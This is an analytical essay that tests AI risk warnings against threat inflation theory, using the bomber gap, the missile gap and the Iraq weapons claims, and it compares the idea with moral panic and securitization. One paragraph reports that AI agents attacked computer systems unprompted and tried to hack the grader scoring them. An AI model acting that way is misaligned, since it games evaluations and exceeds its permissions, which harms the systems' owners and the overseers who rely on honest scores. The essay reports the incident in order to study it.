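# Threat Inflation Theory Applied to AI Safety Advocacy

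## What threat inflation is and who warns about AI

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for warnings that make a danger look larger or nearer than it is. The term came into wide use after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not find the weapons the Bush administration had warned of. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now face much the same complaint, that they exaggerate and that some of them benefit from it. "AI doomers exaggerate" is too vague to check, so judging the complaint requires a definition of threat inflation, signs to look for, and specific claims to examine for those signs.

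### What counts as inflation

The usual definition comes from Thrall and Cramer's introduction to *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a 2009 collection of essays, many of them about Iraq. They define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a danger beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Scope is how much harm the danger could do, and urgency is how soon. A warning can be right about one and inflated about the other. For example, a forecaster who correctly predicts a flood but says it will come tonight, when the river needs a week to rise, has inflated only the urgency. A warning about something terrible is inflated only if it goes beyond what a competent person with nothing to gain would conclude. Such a person may be hard to find, and Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including several of their contributors,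 think the definition is imperfect, but they keep it as a baseline.

The definition does not mention lies, and Benjamin Friedman writes in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that threat inflation "need not involve lying". For example, someone might warn a beginner on the nursery slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories of heli-skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The beginner would be misled because the speaker left out how rarely avalanches happen on that hill. Friedman grants that real cases are seldom so blatant, and that a prudent warning can be hard to tell from an inflated one, especially when warning people is the speaker's job. Many people in AI safety have that job.

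Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, defines "threat inflation" more narrowly, as knowing exaggeration, and uses "threat emphasis" for cases where a speaker sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to prompt action. Under this definition, a sincere alarmist could never inflate a threat, however wrong the alarm. Rosenberg admits that an outsider can hardly tell the two apart without knowing what the speaker intends. The wider definition avoids this problem because it depends on how the warning compares with the evidence, and sincerity can be examined separately.

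Threat deflation is the opposite error, presenting a danger as smaller than a disinterested analysis would. Even a Cato Institute essay that accuses Washington of "unremitting hysteria" about foreign dangers acknowledges that Europe suffered greatly for underestimating Hitler.

### Kaufmann's four markers

A definition does not tell anyone how to spot the thing defined. For that the most useful source is Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war. (The "marketplace of ideas" is the theory that open debate in a democracy weeds out false or self-serving claims.) Kaufmann starts from the fact that evidence about threats is nearly always ambiguous, so a cautious official may lean towards the darker reading without inflating anything. He then lists four features, or markers, that separate inflation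 from ordinary caution:

1. The claim lies outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. The speaker asserts the worst case on question after question, although the questions have little or nothing to do with one another.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to evidence, so that alarming reports pass easily and reassuring ones do not.
4. The argument is circular. Bush administration officials took Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and took the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

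The marker about worst cases relies on probability. Suppose an honest analyst reaches the worst-case answer to a factual question one time in four. If five such questions are unrelated, the chance of reaching it on all five is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand, so someone who does has probably let something other than the evidence determine the answers. But if a single underlying fact drives all five answers, an honest analyst who accepts that fact will reach the worst case every time. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these situations applies to the people warning about it.

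Kaufmann joins the four markers with an "or", so on his account any one of them is enough to show threat inflation, and he finds that the case for the Iraq war met all four. One marker seems too little to establish inflation, and it is safer to treat it as a reason to examine the claim more closely. Three of the four describe how a person argues, and people often argue badly for true conclusions. Only the marker about plausible range compares the claim with anything outside the speaker's own reasoning.

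Stigler (2016) takes that attitude in *The Danger of False Peril*, where he offers military officers a checklist and cautions that no single answer should lead them to downgrade a threat automatically. Most of his questions concern an opposing state, such as whether its leaders are posturing for a home audience or are distracted by economic troubles, and these have no obvious counterpart when the danger is a machine that nobody has built yet. A few carry over to AI, such as how likely the worst case is, whether there is time to wait and see, and whether acting early could make things worse.

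### Why people inflate threats

Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four families, which disagree about where exaggeration enters between an elite's first perception of a danger and the public's belief in it. Realists say that leaders prepare for the worst because they cannot know what their rivals intend, and that this looks like inflation afterwards. Psychological theorists say that people fit new facts to old expectations, cling to their beliefs, and can sincerely mistake their own interest for everyone's. Domestic politics theorists point to the votes, budgets, careers or money that people gain by promoting a threat, and to the weakness of those who might have contradicted them. Constructivists look further back, to the national identity, norms and shared ways of talking that shape what a society regards as threatening.

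Most scholars accept that several causes work together but weigh them differently. Cramer's thesis, *National security panics*, tested eight hypotheses against three Cold War scares and found that domestic politics fitted best. The 2009 volume is more divided. In a 2011 review, Sarah Kreps noted that Kaufmann and Cramer treat the Iraq exaggerations as deliberate, while the political scientist Robert Jervis thinks almost everyone honestly misread scattered evidence about a dictator with a record of using chemical weapons. She also warned that a theory based so heavily on Iraq may lead people to see inflation where there is none. The same caution applies to using the theory on AI.

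The realists argue that at the time of a warning it is mostly impossible to know which estimates are implausible, and that only hindsight settles it. If they are right, Kaufmann's marker about plausible range can't help people judge a warning when it is made. Kaufmann's partial answer is that the information needed to debunk nearly all the Iraq claims existed before the war, inside and outside the government, so some inflated claims can be identified in advance. It is less clear whether this is possible for claims about AI, since they concern systems that do not exist yet rather than stockpiles an inspector could look for.

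### Who warns about AI, and of what

AI safety advocacy is the public effort by researchers, nonprofits, company leaders and campaigners to win action against catastrophic risks from AI. The advocates' ties to the industry vary widely. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a blogger's defence of the advocates, gives a fair sample of them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to invent deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton quit a job at Google in 2023 to warn about where it might lead. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and now runs an AI company, is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking about $2 million in equity. The sample also includes heads of AI companies, who warn about AI while continuing to build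 it.

People who warn about AI use a few recurring terms. *Misuse* means people using AI to cause harm. Amodei (2026) names cyberattacks and bioterrorism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Loss of control* would mean that such a system had become too capable for people to correct or switch off. *Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and the *frontier* is the most advanced AI at a given time.

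A 2026 incident named after OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is an example of misalignment. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Nobody had ordered the attacks, so it was not misuse. The incident injured no one and did little economic damage.

Alexander lists and rejects three of the theories critics offer about why AI companies say such things about their own products: that calling a product deadly advertises its power, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and that the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that leave the field to a few large firms. All three are claims about motive, which is not among Kaufmann's markers of threat inflation. Motive can help explain inflation, as the domestic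 politics family holds, but it does not establish that inflation has occurred, because a person who stands to gain from a warning may be right. People with nothing to gain can also exaggerate, so even if Alexander shows that the warnings are sincere, they could still be inflated, as in the ski slope example.

### Three claims to test

Claim A is a one-sentence statement from 30 May 2023 that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, along with other dangers to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, and the center's director, Dan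 Hendrycks, explained that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks's own list of pathways to disaster included AI-designed bioweapons.

The sentence does not specify how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is or when it might happen. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories endorsed the weaker claim that both dangers should be priorities, not that they are the same size.

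Claim B comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has issued such warnings for two decades. In *Time* in March 2023, he wrote that if someone builds an AI of superhuman intelligence in conditions at all like today's, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes his next line, where he calls this "the obvious thing that would happen".

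Yudkowsky has put it more strongly elsewhere. According to *DoomsdAI*, a profile in DT Next, he told the reporter at their first meeting that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, drops "most likely". In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it says that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In the book's online companion, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the two write that the title does not express complete certainty. They mean it as one would shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, whom a brilliant doctor might conceivably save. The 2023 wording is the fairest one to test because it commits Yudkowsky to a high probability but not to certainty.

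Claim C is the newest. In September 2026, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman replied "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

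Industry staff had already made a more modest request. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement eventually signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, requested government support for developing the tools to pace automated AI research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026) found in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

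Claim C draws most of the suspicion about motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei is asking for a slower race while his company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The three claims need separate verdicts because they assert different kinds of thing. Claim A sets a priority, and a person who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sincerely sign it. The same person would have to reject claim B, which forecasts what would happen if someone built superintelligence under present conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that "the situation is not hopeless" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped), because people can still choose not to build it. Claim C recommends a policy. It could be sound even if AI could never kill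 everyone, since a botnet that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be reason enough for some caution. Refuting B therefore would not refute A or C, and good evidence for A does very little to support B.

The people who warn about AI also disagree with one another, so a single verdict on "AI safety" would cover opposing positions. Yudkowsky wants to shut AI development down. Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to learn much from, and in November 2026 he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how developers and governments behave.

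Kaufmann's markers are also easier to apply to some of the three claims than to others. Claim B puts a high probability on a stated outcome, which can be compared with other people's estimates. Claim A offers little to compare beyond its grouping of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Claim C gives a window of 6 to 12 months from September 2026, or between March and September 2027. That is a looser test than it seems, because Amodei's worry was about what a swarm could be capable of by then, and a working internet in October 2027 would not prove him wrong.

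## How the bomber gap, the missile gap and the Iraq weapons claims were exaggerated

Kaufmann based the four markers on the Iraq War alone, so it makes sense to test them on other warnings whose accuracy is no longer disputed before applying them to AI. The usual Cold War examples are the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap". In both cases, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in weapons that could reach the United States. The markers fit these cases less neatly than they fit Iraq, mainly because most experts were wrong too.

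### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, at an air display over Moscow, American attachés watched 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States, fly past in groups of ten, nine and nine. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection from two retired CIA analysts, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Air Force analysts went on to project a Soviet fleet of about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. They assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they flew. They also worked out the factory's floor space, partly from captured German photographs, and assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice, and that a second factory would follow.

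Most of the 28 Bisons may have been repeat sightings. The CIA's official history, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, says the same ten seem to have circled round and flown past again, though Kaplan notes that nobody has ever confirmed this.

Analysts made a similar mistake a year later. In July 1956 a U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The other bases had no Bisons. Both times, the analysts thought they were looking at a sample when they were probably looking at every Bison the Soviets had.

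The official American estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 of the slower, propeller-driven Bears. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the forecast was more than three times too high. The estimators gave these numbers even though they had admitted that they "lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us" how large a force the Soviets planned.

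Economists were the first to see the error. Edward Proctor's CIA team, which studied Soviet factories, noticed that the tail numbers on Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official figure. By 1957 Proctor's team was sure of this. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that batches of ten fitted everything else it knew.

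The Air Force took for granted that the Soviets meant to strike a long list of American targets, which American planners had calculated would take about 500 bombers. The presumed intention therefore helped produce the number, which then seemed to confirm the intention. This is the circularity in Kaufmann's fourth marker. Kaplan also finds the double standard, with analysts accepting evidence that matched the presumed Soviet aims and explaining away evidence that did not.

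The other two markers are less useful for identifying exaggeration. In 1956 the bomber claim was well within the range of expert opinion, since the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army and the Navy all concurred in the estimate. The Air Force did choose the high answer on shifts, batches and factories, but all three answers followed from a single belief that the Soviets wanted as many bombers as they could get, so the pattern is weak evidence of exaggeration.

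### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that doubled as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Kaplan thinks this did more than the tail numbers to end the bomber dispute, because everyone could keep the same view of Soviet intentions and apply it to a new weapon. In November the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for this, and that the Air Force had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

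That same month a panel that President Eisenhower had asked to study fallout shelters gave him a much broader report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). It is better known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman. The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets "may be able" to launch a missile attack to which the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, would be "almost completely vulnerable". The panel thought the risk would be unacceptable if the country failed to act at once, and it recommended raising military spending by half. Eisenhower kept the report secret and largely ignored it, but its conclusions leaked. In mid-1960, the Soviets had only four launchers.

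The Soviets encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that they had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Proctor, whose team had seen through the bomber figures, co-wrote it with one other person.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo to a senior CIA official, sets out the rival views. Bird and Bird reprint the true figures from later analysis.

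| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

Each service's forecast suited its budget interests. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy did not want the money to go to the Air Force. Yet even the lowest forecast for 1961 was more than ten times too high. This shows a weakness in Kaufmann's marker about plausible range. The marker would not have flagged a 1960 warning of 150 Soviet missiles by the following summer, because the whole range of expert opinion was wrong. It would have flagged only wilder claims, such as the columnist Joseph Alsop's 1959 figure of 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963.

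Politicians used the high estimates of Soviet missile strength to their advantage. In 1958, Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that built America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the missile gap that August and campaigned on it for president in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not explain why in public, because some of his evidence came from secret U-2 flights. He had CIA director Allen Dulles brief Kennedy in July 1960, but Kennedy continued to talk about the gap.

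Kennedy may have been less at fault than this suggests. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that the official forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 had hardly changed by election day. In 1957, the United States had planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, so the government's own figures implied that there would be a gap.

In one of the best critiques from the time, the CIA's *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959), an exasperated official accepted those figures and the coming Soviet lead in missiles, but objected to what people inferred from that lead. The official argued that the Soviets could win a war by surprise only if hundreds of missiles landed on American bomber bases at the same moment without any warning, Soviet air defences dealt with the bombers that escaped, and Soviet leaders were willing to accept whatever damage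 still got through.

The official doubted all of it. The Strategic Air Command could keep a quarter to a third of its bombers ready to leave within 15 minutes, and was so jumpy that small fires in the paint lockers of three or four bases would have sent them into the air. The official estimated that even after a successful surprise attack, at least 100 megatons of American bombs would explode on the Soviet Union. The alarmists assumed the worst about both whether missiles would arrive together and how many casualties a government would tolerate, though these are largely separate questions. Kaufmann's marker about worst cases works well here. The official misjudged the number of missiles but still found the flaw in the warning, because the flaw did not depend on that number.

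The double standard appears here too, although the estimators had some excuse for it. In 1958 CIA scientists noticed that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs and then paused. An expert panel expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August, so the panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified an operational launch site. He thought a force of 500 missiles would have required up to half a million construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

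The estimators nevertheless decided that the lack of firm evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". This was reasonable in itself, since the U-2 had photographed only part of a very large country. But they treated continued missile tests as evidence of deployment without treating the failure to find missiles as evidence against it, so only photographs of every possible site could have changed the estimate.

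The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

The better-known figures, four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, come from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes him as saying that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs". The estimate that September gave a range of 10 to 25, and four matches what analysts worked out later, but the United States had more missiles in either case.

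Nobody in Washington in 1960 could have known the true number of Soviet missiles, but people with access to the secret evidence could have known, as Inlow did, that the forecasts rested on almost no evidence of actual deployment. The CIA later concluded that it had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, while Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Both descriptions seem fair for the official forecasts. The evidence of threat inflation is stronger for the Air Force, which kept predicting a much larger force after the satellite pictures had persuaded everyone else otherwise.

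### Iraq's weapons

In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration made stronger claims about Iraq than its own intelligence agencies did. Its four main claims were that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to getting nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Kaufmann compares each claim with what people knew before the invasion in March 2003.

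The claim that Saddam was undeterrable contradicted what some of the same officials had believed not long before. Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that if Iraq got such weapons they would be "unusable", because using them would bring "national obliteration". In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, made the most persuasive argument that Saddam could not be deterred, citing seven of his supposedly reckless decisions. One was setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, which Pollack took as defiance of an American nuclear threat. But James Baker, who had delivered the threat in person, remembered it as covering only chemical or biological attacks on American troops, and Iraq made no such attacks.

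The evidence for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda was even weaker. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney described as "credible" a report that Mohammed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The report came from a single informant whom Czech intelligence did not find credible. The FBI and CIA had been telling officials since at least that spring that the story was unfounded. Secretary of State Colin Powell later pointed to a terrorist camp in northern Iraq, but the group that ran it wanted to overthrow Saddam and operated in an area he did not control.

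The nuclear claim mattered most, because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than September 11 had. Cheney said Iraq had "reconstituted" its weapons programme. The CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for a bomb, and the British government said Iraq could not make one while sanctions worked. Officials cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, supposedly for enriching uranium. Analysts at the CIA and two government departments had already concluded that the evidence did not support this claim. The tubes had a coating suited to rockets, and Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far more than enrichment would need. Bush also told Congress that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The documents behind his statement were forgeries, and one bore the name of a minister who had been out of power for 11 years.

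International inspectors then spent almost four months in Iraq before the war. By 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme.

The claim about chemical and biological weapons was more defensible. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, points out that people who assumed Iraq had more weapons than it declared had rarely been wrong. Many independent experts thought Iraq probably still had active programmes. David Kay, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, resigned in January 2004, saying "we were all wrong".

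Experts were not certain that Iraq had these weapons, but officials claimed to be. "We know where they are," said Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, ten days after the invasion began. A disinterested analyst could have agreed that Iraq probably had the weapons and still called that statement inflated. Thrall and Cramer's definition refers to scope and urgency, but a speaker can exaggerate how much is known without exaggerating either.

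Kaufmann's verdict that the Iraq case met all four markers holds up, with a qualification on the first:

- **Plausible range:** The claims about deterrence, al-Qaeda and an imminent bomb went beyond what most experts believed. The chemical and biological claim did so only in its certainty.
- **Worst cases:** Whether Saddam feared retaliation has little to do with whether an informant in Prague was telling the truth, or with the coating on a tube. Officials gave the most alarming answer each time.
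- **Double standard:** Cheney trusted one discredited informant, while the administration brushed aside months of inspections. Rumsfeld dismissed reassuring nuclear estimates because experts had supposedly been "flat wrong" in 1991, when they put Iraq five to seven years from a bomb. Inspectors later found that Iraq had probably been four or five years from making enough uranium for one, so the experts had been roughly right.
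- **Circularity:** Kaufmann took his example of this marker, Saddam's intentions and weapons each proving the other, from this case.

Before the war, some claims about Iraq's weapons were easier to check than others. Uranium enrichment needs large buildings that cannot move, so inspectors could be fairly sure that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and they said so publicly. Biological weapons laboratories can be small and mobile, so it remained uncertain whether Iraq had any until Kay's teams had searched the country. Public debate failed to correct even the claims that outsiders could check. Freedman, unlike Kaufmann, stresses that many people believed Iraq was rebuilding its arsenal. But the nuclear claim was inflated whether or not officials believed it, because strong evidence against it was available.

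### The missile gap and the "AI gap"

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article applies this history to the claim that the United States is falling behind China in AI, not to warnings that AI might escape human control. It compares "frothier warnings about an 'AI gap'" with the missile gap, and argues that mistaken fear of a rival can push a country into an unnecessary race. It notes that in 2022 the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips, AI talent and high-impact research. Those facts are too old to settle who is ahead now, but they were a fair answer to the claim at the time.

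Its other example is the atomic bomb. Physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build one because they feared that Germany would get there first. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, but the physicists did not know this. The article grants that they were "surely right" to press for the bomb on the intelligence they had. By the definition used here, their warning was a false alarm but not threat inflation, because a disinterested analyst with the same evidence could have shared their fear. Such an analyst could not have accepted the Air Force's missile forecasts of late 1961 on the evidence available then.

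The comparison with the missile gap is strongest on deception. The article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so lure its rivals into an expensive chase. Khrushchev similarly exaggerated the Soviet missile force, until satellite photographs exposed the deception. Software is harder to verify because satellites cannot photograph what a model can do.

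None of this shows that warnings about AI itself are inflated. Warnings about China's AI usually support building faster, while warnings about losing control of AI usually support slowing down. A person who rejects claim C because China would overtake a slower America is also making a claim about a threat, and the missile gap is a closer precedent for that claim than for Amodei's.

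## Threat inflation, moral panic, technology panic and securitization compared

Critics of AI fears often call them a panic without saying what kind they mean. Besides threat inflation, three established theories could support the claim: moral panic, technology panic and securitization. Each implies different facts. A moral panic needs a group of people for the public to turn against. A technology panic should fade once something newer comes along. Securitization can happen whether or not the danger is real, so proving that it happened does not show that the warnings are wrong.

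### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in a 1972 book on the Mods and Rockers, British youth groups whose seaside disturbances in 1964 caused an outcry. In Cohen's account, people come to see a group or event as a threat to their society's values. The press stereotypes it; editors, bishops and politicians condemn it; and experts offer diagnoses and cures. The trouble then dies down or gets worse. Cohen called the people who take the blame "folk devils".

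Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later drew up five criteria, which Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises:

1. **Concern:** some conduct or event makes people anxious.
2. **Hostility:** people treat those responsible as folk devils.
3. **Consensus:** the condemnation is broad and unified.
4. **Disproportion:** people exaggerate the conduct or the threat it poses.
5. **Volatility:** the alarm flares up suddenly and can vanish as fast.

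Garland thinks this list leaves out soul-searching and the habit of treating the problem as a symptom of wider decay. For example, after a run of fatal shootings in London in 2007, the politician Alan Duncan diagnosed a "collapse of authority" and also cited Britain's binge drinking, asthma and poor foreign-language skills.

The AI warnings plainly meet the first criterion, but they fit the hostility criterion poorly. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reads Cohen the same way. The AI companies are the obvious candidates for that role, yet some of their heads signed claim A (the extinction statement), and one of them made claim C (the call to slow down). Consensus is also missing, since prominent researchers such as LeCun disagree.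 The alarm has not been very volatile either, since Yudkowsky has issued warnings for two decades and claim C came three years after claim A. The remaining criterion, disproportion, is the point in dispute.

Another sociologist, Ungar, describes a kind of dispute that suits AI better. According to Garland, Ungar separates moral panics, which target the failings of weak groups, from "risk society" disputes, in which interest groups fight over scientific claims that are hard to settle. Garland warns against overstating the difference, because fears about health and safety often turn into judgments on how other people live.

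Some sociologists doubt that anyone can measure disproportion. Goode answers them with the case of LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger than the Vietnam War. A year later the journal *Science* published a shoddy study that seemed to show LSD damaging chromosomes, and the press gave the later refutation much less attention. Alcohol, which does harm unborn children, caused no such outrage at the time. Goode therefore judges a reaction by comparing it with the reaction to things that do as much harm or more. He adds that a disproportionate reaction does not make the drug harmless.

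This method needs a record of harm, which exists for LSD and alcohol but not for superintelligence. Another of Goode's clues, whether the horror stories turn out to be false, is more useful here. Investigators can establish what the AI agents did in the Hugging Face incident, even though nobody can yet observe what a more capable swarm would do.

The label also depends on the sympathies of whoever applies it. Garland recalls that after the attacks of September 11, several experts on moral panic declined to use the term, although they noted that the reaction fitted it in most respects. He suspects that it seemed indecent to debunk the reaction of people in such grief. Philip Jenkins could not tell from his knowledge of panics which fears were false. After a decade of arguing that various menaces were overblown, he set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet, but concluded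 that the problem was real and neglected.

### Technology panic

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a recurring pattern of worry about new media, usually on behalf of children. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People start to worry about a technology and blame it for some wider social change. Politicians win credit for opposing it and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can settle much, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

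Some of the early reaction to ChatGPT fits this well. In January 2023 New York City blocked it in schools, and journalists wrote about the death of the college essay. Claims A, B and C fit badly because they are not about children's leisure, and because concern may not move on to a newer technology as it usually does, since the technology most likely to replace today's AI is more capable AI.

Thierer (2013), then at the Mercatus Center, connected technology panic to threat inflation in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. He treats a "technopanic" as a kind of moral panic and threat inflation, which he defines as Thrall and Cramer do, as its most important rhetorical device. If every technopanic involves inflation, a critic has to prove the inflation before using the word, and cannot use the word as evidence for it. Orben's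 definition requires only intense worry about a technology across the population, which could also arise when the technology is dangerous.

Thierer prefers that societies learn by experiment and recover from their mistakes instead of regulating in advance. This approach is sensible for video games, but it cannot answer claim B (that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone), because it assumes that people would survive the mistake and learn from it.

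Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the idea to AI directly. They list four telltale signs of a technopanic mentality in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious talk of godlike machines or the end times
- repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the technology
- calls for sweeping controls, perhaps including surveillance or military force
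- silence about the costs of the proposed measures

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues find examples easily. A *Time* cover in June 2023 read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and the editor Michael Cuenco called for a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war on computers in the *Dune* novels. But a magazine's cover is poor evidence of what the advocates claim. The four signs mostly concern style and remedies, not the size of the danger, and Claim A shows none of them. Yudkowsky's *Time* essay shows the third, because it calls for destroying illegal data centres by airstrike, but hardly the fourth, because it openly accepts some risk of nuclear war as a consequence. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also count the physicist Max Tegmark among their extreme cases for writing that a superintelligence might wipe people out "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Only the conclusion of that sentence is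 extreme; its style is sober. They concede that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly.

### Securitization

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars that includes Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They study what happens when a speaker with some authority tells an audience that the survival of something it values is threatened. If the audience accepts this, it will also accept measures that ordinary politics would rule out, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The scholars treat the warning as a speech act because, like a promise, it does something besides describing the world. Whether the threat exists is a separate matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) says that success shows only that the portrayal was persuasive.

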